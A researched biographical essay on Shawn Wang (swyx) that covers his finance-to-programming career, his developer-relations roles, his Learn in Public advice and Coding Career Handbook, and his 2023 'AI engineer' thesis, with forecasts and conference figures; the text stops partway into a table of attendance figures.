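# Shawn Wang (swyx): from finance and developer relations to AI engineering

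## From finance to software and developer relations, 2016 to 2022

Shawn Wang, who goes by swyx online, is a Singaporean developer, writer and conference organiser in San Francisco. He is co-founder and chief executive of AI Engineer, which holds conferences for programmers who build products on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that can be used for many tasks without retraining. These programmers often send prompts to a model run by its maker through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. Wang also edits Latent Space, a newsletter and podcast about AI, and advises Cognition, which sells a coding agent, an AI that plans, writes and tests code over many steps with little supervision. AI became his main subject only after 2022. For the four years before that, he worked in developer relations (DevRel), where staff teach, write, give talks and build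 communities to help outside programmers use a company's product, and report those programmers' complaints to the company. His later job titles used a wider term, developer experience (DX), which means both how easy a product is for programmers to learn and use and the job of improving it. Before he moved into software, he worked in finance, which had been his ambition since high school.

### Leaving finance

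Wang wrote code for years before he called himself a programmer. At the bank Standard Chartered, he traded derivatives and wrote tools in Haskell to price options. He then analysed the shares of technology, media and telecoms companies at Balyasny Asset Management, a hedge fund. The names of both employers come from *swyx*, a profile page published by his own company, AI Engineer. On the podcast Screaming in the Cloud, he recalled that programming at the fund in 2014 and 2015 amounted to a Python script that gathered data on a timer, and that he had to get out of bed to restart it when it failed.

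There are two accounts of why Wang left finance. freeCodeCamp, a provider of free online programming courses, says in the introduction to its podcast interview with him that he burned out at 30, left a job that paid $350,000 a year and decided to learn to code. Wang gives his own account in *What you can do in a decade* (2026), a retrospective he published on his fortieth birthday. He writes that his hedge-fund career "abruptly ended with my boss suddenly leaving us", and that he then worked at Sentieo, a financial software company, before deciding to learn programming properly.

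The earliest record, Wang's December 2017 post *No. Zero. Days* on freeCodeCamp's forum, supports the longer account. In the post, the boss announces his departure, "essentially firing the team he used to manage". Unlike the podcast's introduction, the post also includes Wang's admission that he was only average at the work, in an industry that no longer had room for average people. He then took a job at a finance startup and found it a dead end. He does not name the startup, but the description fits Sentieo.

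The $350,000 salary probably came from Wang's hedge-fund job, which ended months before he opened a JavaScript course, rather than from the job he gave up for programming. In Codementor's *No Zero Days* (2018), a shorter account of the same story, he calculates that the raise in his first software job would repay a $17,000 coding school at least twice over within a year. He mentions six-figure offers, the first above $120,000, which could not easily be a raise on $350,000.

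Burnout may still have played a part. Wang told AWS.fm, another podcast, that he disliked the stress of finance. But the Codementor article describes him burning out from coding, in April and May 2017. Wang had lost his place in one career and was stuck in the job after it, though the short version of the story suggests that he gave up a fortune to follow a calling.

### Learning to program

Sentieo hired Wang in New York in 2016 as a nontechnical product manager, someone who decides what software should do but doesn't build it. He devised a feature called Similar Tables, for which the company sought a patent, and left before the patent was granted. According to the retrospective, he learned from the experience that he could get nothing done without first persuading engineers to do it for him.

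He started on freeCodeCamp's exercises in late November 2016 and finished its three certificates by the following spring. His rule was to do something every day, however small. By June he was making dashboards and small analysis tools that his colleagues used daily, and a competitor had approached him about a job. That convinced him to pay for teaching. He attended Fullstack Academy, an intensive programming school, from August to October 2017, and accepted a software job in December.

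Wang offered this timetable to other career changers as a road map, so his circumstances matter. He already knew some VBA, Python and Haskell, had no dependents, and paid the school's $17,000 out of savings. In 2017 he described his study as a second full-time job alongside a nine-to-five, with days and weeks of leave taken to speed it up. He did not write until 2026 about a two-month sabbatical in Chiang Mai, Thailand, where he worked through tutorials from morning to midnight and concluded that it still wasn't enough. Someone who followed the published plan on evenings and weekends would have studied for far fewer hours than he did. Wang never presented his result as typical, though. He put himself above the 90th percentile of graduates from such schools, credited luck as well as preparation, and warned that plenty of graduates were still unemployed months later.

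Wang's first engineering job was at Two Sigma, a hedge fund, where he was a front-end engineer, building the parts of web applications that users see. He now calls it a bad first job. In GitNation's *Shawn Swyx Wang*, an interview about his career, he explains that he was learning little at work, so he looked for teachers at New York's programming meetups, where he began to speak, and wrote blog posts about what he learned. According to a biography he circulated in January 2025, which he keeps in the archive on his site's *Hey, I’m swyx* page, he "led developer tooling at AWS, Two Sigma" and three startups. The claim about Two Sigma is hard to reconcile with a first engineering job that lasted well under a year. His current biography omits the phrase.

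### Four employers

Netlify, which hosts websites and the small pieces of server code behind them, hired Wang in 2018 as about its fortieth employee. Its founder, Matt Biilmann, had first contacted him less than a week after Wang came up with the idea he called Learn in Public, and all the interviews were remote. Wang recalled in *Farewell, Netlify* (2020) that he had never done developer relations professionally or given a conference talk. Netlify called its advocates developer experience engineers. Wang says in Heavybit's *Ep. #15, Learning in Public with Shawn “Swyx” Wang* that he at first thought the label was a gimmick, but the work included building integrations with other products and organising users to help one another. He also taught workshops and worked on Netlify Dev, a tool for running a Netlify project on one's own machine. He reports in *Netlify Year One - 360 Review* that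 after a year his colleagues praised his diligence and his feel for what programmers were talking about, and listed "communication" three times among the things to improve.

His last day there was 20 March 2020. On 29 May he joined Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, as a senior developer advocate for Amplify, a set of tools that packages AWS's storage, database and login services for app developers. The pandemic had complicated his visa, and he started from Singapore, at least a month late. In *Bringing AWS to App Developers* (2020), he estimated that this cost him $70,000 in earnings. His job was to give demonstrations and talks, and for one demonstration he built a home-made version of Dropbox. He stayed less than ten months, though he later said on AWS.fm that he had spent a year there. GitHub's *Why Invest in Developer Community?* (2021), the notice for a talk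 on 18 March 2021, already lists him as Head of Developer Experience at Temporal.

Temporal makes open-source software that keeps long-running business processes going when parts of them fail. Wang was the first to hold his title there. In *Shawn Wang / swyx @ Infra Eng*, a February 2022 interview with lethain (2022), he described the job as covering everything a programmer encounters when getting to know a product: the first talk or article, the documentation, the design of the code libraries and the community of other users. In principle, developer experience includes developer relations and adds the power to fix things, but he conceded that in practice most of it is still developer relations, since engineers generally know how to build a product but are terrible at getting it noticed.

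Later in 2022 he moved to Airbyte, again as head of developer experience. Airbyte's software copies a company's data from its many separate services into one store for analysis, as his Python script had done at the hedge fund. This was his first job fully in management, but he still wrote. His author page on Airbyte's site, *swyx*, includes posts from the end of that year on the results of a survey of data engineers and a preview of the company's first conference. He also started Latent Space in 2022.

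### The case for Temporal

*Temporal - the iPhone of System Design*, the essay in which Wang announced his move, is the clearest example of what someone in such a job produces. He told AWS.fm that he held it back for six months while he learned the product and practised the pitch. The essay is for programmers who build products and have never heard of a workflow engine, and it starts with a problem they have faced.

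A task such as an online order may have to pass through three services in turn: A charges the card, B reserves the stock, and C books the courier. B limits how many requests it accepts, so it sometimes rejects one immediately and the caller has to try again later. C often goes down without reporting a failure, which leaves the program waiting forever for an answer. A programmer can handle B's rejections by saving the unfinished task in a database and setting a timer to retry it. C needs the same, plus a second timer that determines when to stop waiting. If a company does this for every service it runs, it ends up with more code for timers and queues than for the business itself.

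Wang's first step is to move retries and time limits into one central program, an orchestrator, that every team shares. The orchestrator can also fail, so his second step is to use event sourcing. The system keeps a history of every step and relies on that history alone to determine where the work stands. If C stops responding and the machine running the order then crashes, a replacement machine reads the history, finds that A and B have finished, and resumes at C. Ordinary logging added afterwards can't guarantee this, because a program can finish a task and crash before recording it, or record a task and crash before finishing it.

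However, if C booked the courier and only its reply was lost, the retry will request a second courier. Wang openly accepts this because he would rather repeat work than lose it, and he relies on an identifying key in each request so that C can recognise duplicates.

The third step is the one in the slogan "workflows as code". Many competing systems require programmers to list the steps of a process, in order, in a configuration file. Real processes have conditions and loops, so these have to be added to the file, which becomes a clumsy programming language without a programming language's tools. Wang illustrates this by setting one such file, in Google's format, beside a few lines of JavaScript that do the same thing. With Temporal, the process is an ordinary program, which programmers can test, search and keep under version control. However, Temporal recovers by replaying the history through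 the code, so the code has to take the same path each time, and Temporal's libraries run it in a controlled environment to make sure that it does.

Wang did none of the engineering behind Temporal, and he did not coin its slogan, which *Temporal: Open Source Workflows as Code* used in October 2020, while he was still at AWS. He contributed a way of explaining the product in which each step fixes a fault in the one before, and he adapted it for a nine-minute talk, a thirty-minute talk, a two-hour workshop and several podcasts. His essay is also an advertisement, with a business case and a link to job openings. Wang reports that users' production failures fell from weekly to almost none, but he gives no figures and names no user. He is more open about the gaps, including thin documentation and the lack of a production-ready library for Node.js or Python, which it was part of his job to close.

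It is hard to establish how much this earned Temporal, as Wang has acknowledged. He told lethain that a typical person needs more than ten encounters with a product before taking it seriously, that a large customer can take up to two years to sign, and that one such customer may be worth 100,000 times the median. He thinks most DX metrics can show that nothing is broken but not that anything is working. Years later, on the podcast Scaling DevTools, he said that Temporal's first sale, worth $4 million, had come from a long period of open-source use together with selling to executives, and that developer relations was not normally the main driver of such sales. His own effect on sales is also hard to measure because he spent less than two years at Netlify and at most ten months at AWS, so he often left before a slow customer could have decided whether to buy.

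### Communities and forecasts

Alongside his paid work, Wang helped run two communities of programmers. The larger was the Reddit forum for React, a widely used JavaScript library for building web interfaces. Dan Abramov of the React team made him a moderator in 2018 after noticing his writing. By Wang's count, the forum grew from about 40,000 members to more than 200,000 while he was a moderator, though React's popularity must account for much of that. His clearest contribution was a thread for beginners, with a promise that every question would be answered. The thread kept the rest of the forum interesting to experts, and in some months he wrote most of the answers himself.

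Wang built Svelte Society nearly from nothing. Svelte is a smaller rival to React. In 2019, Wang heard that London was about to hold the first Svelte meetup and announced one for New York, with no speakers and no venue. About 50 people had joined within a week. When the pandemic came, the organisers in New York, London and Stockholm merged their groups into one online society. By his figures, it had some 7,000 members in early 2021, passed 10,000 that year and later exceeded 15,000. The Svelte project named him one of its first twelve community ambassadors.

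He also wrote essays about where web programming was going. On AWS.fm he said their method came from his finance career, where an analyst would survey an industry, identify the players and the trend, and take a position. *The Third Age of JavaScript* (2020) divides the language's history into periods of about ten years. In the first, people built the language, and in the second they built a sprawling set of tools around it. Wang argued that in the third, starting in 2020, new tools would discard old assumptions, combine many separate jobs in one program, and often be written in faster languages such as Rust.

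In *The Self Provisioning Runtime* (2021), Wang noted that programmers must write an application and then separately describe the databases, queues and servers it needs. He predicted that the two would converge, so that the system running a program would determine from the code what resources it needed and supply them. He gave Temporal as a partial example because it creates timers and task queues as the code calls for them, but he acknowledged that people still had to monitor and scale it.

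The third essay, *The End of Localhost* (2022), was the most controversial. Programmers call their own machine "localhost", and Wang argued that most development would move from it to the cloud, as it already had at Google, Facebook and Shopify. Development environments would then be identical, disposable and close to the system customers use. Willison, in *The End of Localhost*, agreed. He had run the team responsible for local environments at the ticketing company Eventbrite, and had concluded that in a large enough group somebody will always find a new way to break theirs. By Wang's own account, everyone on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, hated the idea. One critic on Twitter objected that it would hand what little power programmers had left to a few private platforms. Wang was still working on localhost himself, and his own objection to the cloud was speed. Putting a preview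 online took him about ten seconds, while his laptop showed a change in milliseconds.

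## Learn in Public and The Coding Career Handbook

Wang says his best-received posts were about careers, not technology. The best known is *Learn In Public*, a short essay he drafted in 2018 that volunteers have translated into nine languages. It advises readers to publish notes, examples and questions while they are still learning a subject. Wang calls the resulting blog posts, cheat sheets, talks, forum answers, videos and cartoons "learning exhaust". Jim Nielsen, an early reader, wrote in a note on the essay that the metaphor made writing feel more feasible, since nobody expects a by-product to be as well written as Hemingway's work.

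### The argument and its first case

Each step of the essay's argument is meant to lead to the next. Wang says teaching is the best way to learn because, in AI Engineer's summary, explaining a problem exposes gaps in understanding. Publishing the explanation lets strangers correct the remaining errors. Learners write for themselves as they were three months earlier, so beginners can start without an audience. Experienced programmers notice people who are learning in earnest and begin to help them. Learners who do jobs these experts want done get one-to-one teaching that they couldn't buy, and the experts reach many people by teaching one, because the learner publishes the lessons. Soon strangers ask the learner for help, and eventually they offer to pay for it.

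Wang doesn't present this as a new idea. He links to Patrick McKenzie, who advised programmers never to end the week with nothing to show; Chris Coyier on working in public; Rachel Thomas on why everyone should blog; Julia Evans on blogging about one's own struggles; and Jeff Atwood and Kent C. Dodds. He kept adding links for years, so the list is partly a reading list rather than a record of what he had read in 2018.

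His own year fits the argument closely. In his retrospective, he says that dev.to, a blogging site for programmers, pushed him to write his first technical posts by sponsoring a New York event. He then wrote about React Suspense, a new feature that showed a placeholder while part of a web page waited for its data, and this writing led Dan Abramov to make him a moderator of React's Reddit forum. Wang gave his first conference talk, at React Rally, and Netlify hired him as a developer advocate. The next year he and Abramov worked together on what became Wang's most famous talk, about another React feature, Hooks.

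Wang's career fits his theory less well once the events are in order. The Suspense posts and Abramov's notice came before the essay, and Netlify's founder got in touch within a week of Wang having the idea. Wang was generalising from a few very good months, so his career in 2018 can illustrate the theory but not test it. Timing probably helped too, because Suspense was new and few people had explained it. An equally good post about a ten-year-old feature would have given the React team no reason to write back.

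### Learning by explaining

Psychologists have tested whether people learn by explaining, and have found a modest benefit. *The Retrieval Practice Hypothesis in Research on Learning by Teaching*, a review, reports that, with some exceptions, students learn from explaining material to others, even in writing to an invented student. One proposed reason is that the explainer has to select what matters, organise it and connect it to what they already know.

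Ribosa and Duran pooled 23 studies of students who created teaching materials. They found an average gain of 0.17 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.31), according to *Learning by creating teaching materials*. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who made materials would score higher than about 57% of the comparison group. Some comparison students used other helpful methods, such as recalling the material from memory or tutoring face to face, so the figure understates the advantage over doing nothing. *Learning by creating teaching materials* disputes the choice of studies, only some of which explicitly told students to write for another learner. Even so, these results don't support Wang's subtitle, "The fastest way to learn".

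Writing for one's past self makes Wang's advice easier to start on, but it may reduce the benefit. *Interactivity* describes an experiment in which people who explained material to a partner face to face did better on new problems than people who explained it to themselves. A past self falls somewhere in between, because that reader needs things spelled out but can't ask questions. Wang's near-daily developer blog, which he says he writes only for himself, is close to explaining to oneself. The research gives more support to the workshops he recommends later in the essay, where a confused student can interrupt.

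### Feedback and mentors

A post written for one's past self may also attract no corrections, because nobody reads it. After two years of talking to a couple of hundred people about learning in public, Wang conceded that it was still too hard to start, because people blogged for their past selves, got no readers and lost interest.

His remedy is *Pick Up What They Put Down*. The learner chooses someone who knows more, waits for that person to release something new, and responds to it in public. If it's a code library, the learner tries it, reports bugs, asks about anything confusing in the documentation, builds a demo and writes about it. If it's a talk, the learner summarises it in their own words. The learner then tags the creator on social media. The work has to be new because creators are still thinking about their latest work and have had little feedback on it. Wang also draws on *Hooked*,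 Nir Eyal's book on habit-forming products, to argue that waiting for a response they can't predict gives learners a reason to do it again. He "virtually" guarantees that anyone who does this with three new releases will hear back about at least one, and suggests doing it twelve times in a year.

Wang gives one good example, Tan Li Hau, who became a maintainer of Svelte by working through the to-do notes in its code, but he gives no figures to support the guarantee. The method also favours praise over correction. Wang tells readers to respond only to work they love, and observes that creators who are shy about promoting themselves will happily repost a stranger's compliments. A beginner may keep going because of a repost, but won't learn from it what they got wrong. Wang also says the trick works because so few people do it, so it would work less well if most of his readers took it up.

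Among people who learn in public, programmers who livestream their coding come closest to getting instant corrections. In interviews for *Towards Supporting Programming Education at Scale via Live Streaming* (2020), streamers named help and rewards from viewers among their three main reasons for streaming. *An Exploratory Study of Live-Streamed Programming* (2019) describes one developer who heard from a Google recruiter because of his streams and another who got several job opportunities. A third said his profile hadn't grown at all, though he had inspired someone who later got a job at Microsoft through her own streaming.

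So the later steps do happen to some people, but interviews with streamers don't show how often, because they mostly miss those who tried it and gave up. Wang's supporting stories have the same problem. He quotes Nathan Barry, who was about as skilled as Chris Coyier when Coyier started a tutorial site in 2007. Coyier taught what he knew and Barry didn't, and years later Coyier asked the public for $3,500 to redesign the site and raised $89,697. But Barry chose the example because Coyier had succeeded. Someone who wrote tutorials from 2007 and earned nothing would not have made it into the book. A fair test would follow a group of beginners from their first post and count the ones who stopped.

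### Visibility and competence

Wang says, without giving a source, that 80% of developers are "dark", meaning that they don't write, speak or take part in public discussion of technology. The notes to *Learn in Public*, his episode of the podcast Career Chats, link to the likely origin of the idea, Scott Hanselman's *Dark Matter Developers* (2012). Hanselman, who works at Microsoft, put the unseen share at 99% and called this a hypothesis he and a colleague had formed. Greg Wilson's *Exoplanets* (2019) put the visible share at "1% or 5%".

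Wang's own numbers from the React forum put the silent share well above his 80%. He estimated that of roughly 300,000 monthly visitors, 2,000 commented and 100 regularly submitted anything, which leaves more than 99% silent. Those numbers don't settle the share for programmers in general, since someone who never posts on Reddit may still speak at meetups. The argument holds as long as most programmers are quiet, and everyone cited here agrees that they are. But the 80% figure suits the essay, which Wang says is about being in the top fifth. If 80% of developers are silent, anyone who publishes is automatically in the top fifth, though only for visibility.

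Hanselman thought visible developers had a lot to learn from less visible ones, who were quietly finishing useful work with mature tools. Some of them replied to his post. One had a three-hour daily commute, and another followed all the latest techniques but preferred to spend free time with family or playing the guitar.

Wang knows that people confuse visibility with skill, and he comes close to telling beginners to exploit it. He first advises them to be open about their inexperience. Later, when strangers take them for experts, he says, "Don't tell them you aren't." The designer Maggie Appleton makes the same observation more cheerfully in *Gathering Structures*, an essay on running events. She writes that people will overestimate the competence of anyone who learns in public and invite them to exclusive events where they have "no right to be". The essay dates from February 2024, according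 to Waylon Walker's feed reader, but the remark circulated after Willison (2026) quoted it in April. Appleton counts this as a benefit, and it is one for the writer, but it also makes invitations and job offers poor evidence that the writer has learned much. A quieter programmer who knew more may have missed out on them.

Wang describes the harm from public mistakes as a loss of pride, and on Career Chats he said that people can learn a great deal online "for the low, low price of your ego". But a public error does more harm to a programmer whose colleagues already doubt them than to a former hedge-fund analyst with savings. It can also mislead readers, because a beginner's wrong answer may stay online long after the beginner knows better. Below the essay, Wang reproduces a note on knowledge-sharing at NASA's Goddard centre, which warns that people can find outdated information and cling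 to it.

Wang replied to some of this in *How To Learn In Private* (January 2020). He doesn't think everything should be public, or even that everyone should learn in public. He says "Learn More In Public" would be a more realistic slogan, because most people keep all their learning private and would gain by making perhaps 1%, 5%, 10% or 30% of it public. This claim is much easier to defend than the original essay's and fits the modest research results better, but it still assumes that most people would benefit, and he offers no evidence for that beyond experience. The rest of the post is about studying alone by reading source code, taking searchable notes and practising at the edge of one's ability. In DataTalks.Club's *Questions and Answers* (2021), he told a questioner concerned about parents' lack of time to reuse material from work and set aside an hour or two before the working day.

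### The Handbook

On 10 April, three weeks after leaving Netlify, Wang announced a book of career advice in *I'm Writing A Book!* (2020) and said he would start writing that day. He called it the scariest thing he had done in years, because he was only one person. He offered 100 presale copies at half price. In *Launching the Coding Career Handbook!*, he reports that the announcement brought in $4,000 and that a tweet from Abramov doubled this. Presales passed $11,000 before the book came out, two months late. About a third of the presale money came from one tweet by the expert he had impressed in 2018.

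The sales page for *The Coding Career Handbook* gives its length as 40 chapters and about 450 pages. The book alone cost $59. For $99, buyers also got an audiobook, updates and access to a private community, and for $149 they got commentary and recordings of Wang at work. A quarter of the text was reworked blog posts. It has four parts, which the chapter list of a later course edition, DevPath's *The Coding Career Handbook*, makes easy to see:

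| Part | What it covers | Sample chapters |
|---|---|---|
| Guides | The stages of a career, in order | The first job hunt; From junior to senior |
| Principles | Habits for any stage | Learn in Public; Clone Open Source Apps; Write, A Lot |
| Strategies | Large, infrequent choices | Specialist vs. Generalist; Betting on Technologies |
| Tactics | Particular skills | Negotiating; Conference CFPs (proposals for talks); Side Projects |

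One of the strategy chapters grew out of *Learning Gears* (2019), which answers the question people asked Wang most often, how to begin. It describes three ways of learning in public, which differ in how much the learner promises other people. An Explorer covers a lot of ground quickly and publishes rough notes on no particular theme, spending about a day on each. A Connector spends weeks or months making talks, tutorials and cheat sheets for others, which forces them to fill gaps they could otherwise ignore. A Miner spends years on one important, neglected problem, doing research and building tools and a community around it. Wang tells beginners to start as Explorers and most people to settle as Connectors. He calls these gears, not levels, because people should shift between them as their circumstances change. The Handbook adds a fourth gear.

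By these definitions, Wang was an Explorer when he wrote his Suspense posts and a Connector when he helped build the guides to using React with TypeScript, and he became a Miner in 2023 with his essay on the AI engineer. His advice is weakest on the decision to become a Miner. He says people will know when they've struck gold and can switch gears if it turns out to be a dud, but he also says that mining takes years, and he doesn't explain how to recognise a dud before those years have passed.

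The sales page calls some of the book's ideas "simply universal". Wang is more careful in Educative's *Preface*, from another course edition. He writes that he can't guarantee success, that he isn't an expert, and that his evidence is his own career plus hundreds of hours of listening to other people's stories. Zell Liew, a fellow developer who bought 100 copies at the $99 tier and gave away 99, was less restrained. He promoted the book in *Giving away 99 copies of The Coding Career Handbook by Shawn Wang* (2020) with an affiliate link and the familiar $350,000 story. He also wrote that Wang had started from "0 experience in coding", which leaves out the code Wang wrote in finance.

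Wang made the Handbook free and open source in August 2026, according to AI Engineer. The market for paid programming lessons had shrunk by then. In July, Willison quoted Josh Comeau, who sells courses, as saying that his new course was on track to sell about a third of the usual number and that other course creators had also seen revenue fall by more than half. Comeau mostly blamed AI, because people doubted that programming jobs would last and could get tutoring from a language model.

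### Advice to juniors when agents write the code

"Code will always be the easiest part of a coding career", Wang wrote in the preface. Coding agents have made this truer than it was in 2020, and the chapters on the other parts of a career have aged well. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay that Willison discussed in June 2026, argue that three things now limit software work: deciding what to build, verifying the result and answering for it, and understanding the code and the business well enough to do both. When Wang was asked in 2021 how to become a senior developer, he recommended writing more documentation, internal design documents, and reviews of what a team had just done. An agent can draft all of these, but junior developers who work out the reasoning themselves are practising the skills that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

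The advice on getting hired has held up less well. Wang told DataTalks.Club that people who want a different role should join a company first and transfer internally. That is sensible for anyone who can get in, but Willison reported in June that American students were facing far fewer internships than usual. A public portfolio also proves less than it used to. In *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop*, Andrew Losowsky (2026) said he had to sort through a huge number of AI-generated applications to hire an engineer for the news organisation The Markup. The programmer Tom MacWright, whom Willison also quoted in June, had received applications that linked to generated portfolio sites, which linked to generated projects. He said he learned nothing from them about the applicants except which tools they used.

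Cloning an existing application, which has its own chapter in the Handbook, is still a good exercise for someone who writes the code themselves and gets stuck on it. It's weak evidence for an employer, who can't tell from the finished code who wrote it. Summarising a new library on release day is also less valuable now, because its creator can get a summary from a model in seconds. A report of a bug the learner hit while building something real is still worth the creator's time.

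Live work is harder to fake. Wang said in 2021 that he had skipped some technical interviews because the interviewer had watched him write code or attended one of his workshops. A meetup talk followed by questions gives an employer similar evidence. MacWright complained that the applicants "haven't put themselves out there", which is roughly what Wang recommends doing. But the benefits Wang promised depended on other people seeing a beginner's questions. A beginner who now takes every question to a model will probably get a faster answer, but senior programmers won't see the question.

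## The AI engineer: essay, podcast and conferences

Wang learned about AI in public too. In 2023 he and Alessio Fanelli of Decibel, a venture capital firm, added a podcast to Latent Space, the newsletter Wang had started the year before. Their guests built models, the infrastructure behind them and products that used them. Wang came to AI as a developer rather than a researcher. AI Engineer's biography of him mentions missed chances to join an AI lab and a deep-learning education he didn't take further.

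Wang's best-known essay on AI, *The Rise of the AI Engineer*, appeared in Latent Space in June 2023. He predicted that software engineering would produce a new specialism, the AI engineer, as it had already produced the data engineer and the site reliability engineer, who keeps large services running. AI engineers would build products on models that somebody else had trained. Wang wrote that he was "calling attention to this trend rather than starting it". He also ended the essay with "Let's make this a thing" and announced a conference for AI engineers.

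### Why Wang expected a new job

The argument starts from the fact that foundation models can do tasks nobody trained them for, sometimes with a few examples and sometimes with none. Their makers therefore don't fully know what the models can do. An outsider who spends enough time with a model and knows a field that researchers have neglected may find a use for it before the researchers do. Wang's example is Jasper, which applied language models to marketing copy.

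He wrote that in 2023 these outsiders could do with API documentation and a spare afternoon what had taken a research team five years in 2013. He repeated the comparison in a talk also called *The Rise of the AI Engineer* (2023), at an event hosted by the technology writer Gene Kim, and linked it to an xkcd cartoon about computer vision. The cartoon is a joke rather than a measurement, but by then software could recognise what was in a photograph with a single API call.

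Turning to supply, Wang estimated that the world had about 5,000 researchers on large language models (LLMs) and about 50 million software engineers. The big laboratories had hired most of the researchers, and startups were raising money to buy chips, with Inflection raising $1.3 billion. An ordinary company could afford neither the researchers nor the chips, but it could pay to use the resulting models through an API if it had programmers who knew how to work with them.

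Those programmers could also work in a different order, which Wang calls "fire, ready, aim". Previously, an insurer that wanted software to sort claims letters had to label thousands of them and train a model before anyone could try the software. With an API, a programmer can show the claims staff a rough version within a week and may learn that they would rather have summaries. The insurer needs to collect data and train its own model only if the rough version proves useful.

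Wang concluded that a new job would form between researchers and ordinary programmers. In the talk he placed the boundary between the ML engineer's work and the AI engineer's at inference, when a trained model starts answering requests, though he called it a dotted line. He rejected the title "prompt engineer" because he thought most of the work lay in code that decides when to call a model, what to give it and what to do with the answer.

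Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, agreed. Wang quotes his prediction that there will be significantly more AI engineers than ML engineers, and that people can succeed in the role "without ever training anything". The endorsement helped the essay, but it wasn't independent. In a July 2025 RedMonk interview, *How Shawn (swyx) Wang Defines the AI Engineer*, Wang said Karpathy was a mentor who had guided the original post.

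Wang thought AI engineers needed their own title because there were so many new models, tools and papers that keeping up had become a full-time job. The points above explain well why programmers could build AI products and why companies would need them to, but they don't justify a separate title, since any web developer can call an API.

### A thousand times cheaper

In the essay, Wang supposes that programmers and product managers outnumber data scientists and ML engineers by 100 to 1,000 times, and that prompting lets them move 10 to 100 times faster. He combines these estimates to conclude that AI engineers can validate products "1,000-10,000x cheaper".

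The top of that range is a slip, since 1,000 times 100 is 100,000. More importantly, he shouldn't have multiplied at all. Suppose an ML team needs 50 weeks to collect data and train a model, and a programmer with an API can test the same idea in half a week to five weeks. At equal pay, the test is 10 to 100 times cheaper. A thousand other programmers make this one cheaper only if competition lowers wages, and the AI engineers in Wang's essay were earning $300,000 at Anthropic and $900,000 at OpenAI. Extra people let the whole industry test more ideas at once, which is a more believable claim.

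Wang's headcount ratio is plausible enough. In *The 1,000x AI Engineer* (2023), his keynote at the first conference, he estimated that there were about 100,000 data scientists and ML engineers and 40 to 100 million developers, or 400 to 1,000 developers for each data scientist or ML engineer. He offers no source for the speed ratio, and it applies only to prototypes. Criticising careless AI-assisted coding, he told RedMonk that the last 20% of a project is the majority of the work. If so, even an instant prototype would save less than half the work of building a finished product.

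### The forecast for 2028

In June 2023, the job site Indeed had ten times as many openings for ML engineers as for AI engineers. Wang also predicted that this ratio would invert within five years, by mid-2028.

The closest recent count is from a different job board, InterviewStack, which had 4,781 American openings for ML engineers and 4,091 for AI engineers in May 2026 (Gnana, 2026, *AI Engineer vs Machine Learning Engineer in 2026*). If the two boards are roughly comparable, the ML engineers' lead shrank from ten to one to less than 1.2 to one in three years. AI engineers could easily be ahead by 2028. But an inverted ratio, with ten AI engineers to one ML engineer, looks unlikely by then, because it would take nearly a twelvefold change in about two years, after a change of less than ninefold in the previous three.

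Monthly counts are also unstable. Gnana (2026) reports in *AI Is Rewriting the Machine Learning Engineer Job in 2026* that the same board had 3,849 openings for ML engineers in June. That is fewer than the May figure for AI engineers.

Employers have meanwhile blurred the two jobs Wang was comparing. Gnana found that 52.2% of those June openings asked for both traditional machine learning and newer generative AI skills. LinkedIn's list of fast-growing jobs even gives "AI engineer" and "ML engineer" as two names for one occupation, according to Outlook Business' *AI Roles Lead LinkedIn's Fastest-Growing Jobs in 2026* (2026). Wang could therefore be right about the job titles even as the distinction between the jobs disappears.

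The title has spread. LinkedIn found that "AI engineer" was the fastest-growing job title among young workers (CBS News, *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says*). Some of this growth must be relabelling. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that the number of kinds of American job with at least five advertisements that had AI in the title rose from 159 in early 2023 to 822 in early 2026. The 2026 advertisements included one for a physical therapist and one for an estate agent. Wang made his forecast near the start of this rise, when almost any count of AI titles was about to increase.

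Wang told Kim's audience in 2023 that it was humbling to know more of the fundamentals than somebody who earned more, because it suggested you had learned the wrong thing. So far, though, employers still pay more for the fundamentals. In May 2026, the median base salary on InterviewStack's job board was $165,000 for ML engineers and $145,000 for AI engineers.

### Whether it is just software engineering

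One objection is that building on an API is ordinary programming with a new supplier. Wang partly concedes this in the essay, where he says that regular software engineers are perfectly capable of building AI software. In a 2025 interview, RedMonk analyst Kate Holterhoff asked him whether everyone should just be called an engineer once everyone used AI. He called that "sloppy thinking", because it implies that nobody gains by specialising. He argued that a front-end developer will beat a generalist at front-end work, and that somebody who spends a hundred hours a week on language models will beat a programmer who dabbles in them. He admitted that he had no objective evidence for this, and said that "you just have to believe" specialisation means something.

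He is probably right that specialists are better at the work, but that doesn't guarantee them a lasting job title. Holterhoff, who has a colleague who used to be a database administrator, hears much less about that title now, even though companies still need people who understand databases. The same could happen to AI engineers if every programmer learns the basics.

Wang's definition makes the objection harder to answer. Since the 2023 keynote, he has counted three kinds of AI engineer: programmers who use AI tools, programmers who build AI products, and coding agents. His case for specialisation applies only to those who build AI products, because using AI tools is now an ordinary part of programming and coding agents don't have careers.

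Better support came from Andrew Ng. Wang had "guaranteed" that the best AI engineers never took Ng's online machine-learning courses. In June 2025 Ng described a sought-after new group of "GenAI Application Engineers", who build quickly with AI components and also use AI to write their code (quoted in Willison 2025). This was much the same role that Wang had described, under a different name.

Wang was relaxed about people who call themselves AI engineers without earning the title. He told RedMonk that adding AI to a LinkedIn profile is largely branding, which makes sense for each person but defeats its purpose when everyone does it. When Holterhoff doubted that the AI engineers she met at conferences really kept up with every model, he said "Probably not, but that's okay" and described the role as an ideal to aim for.

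He also told her that AI engineering would be the last job, since engineers automate everyone else's work, including that of research scientists. But one of his three kinds of AI engineer isn't human. If agents become good enough to automate research, they will presumably also be good enough to do the engineering, so a person may not be doing the last job.

### The conferences

Wang planned the first AI Engineer Summit, in 2023, for 500 people. He had never run a conference of that size, so he founded the series with Benjamin Dunphy, who ran Reactathon, a conference for React programmers. Wang had been to NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, where the programme centred on graduate students' papers and companies came to hire the students. He thought a lot of good work now went into products instead of papers. OpenAI had not yet held a developer day.

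The series grew quickly, though nearly all the figures come from people with an interest in promoting it. The sponsor Neo4j's *AI Engineer World's Fair* listing gives the speaker count for the first World's Fair, the larger event that followed the summit. AI Engineer's *World's Fair* (2025) page advertised an audience of 3,000 before the 2025 event, and Wang gave the same number afterwards.

| Event | Attendance | Speakers | Whose figures |
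|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, 2023 | 500 planned | not given | Latent Space |
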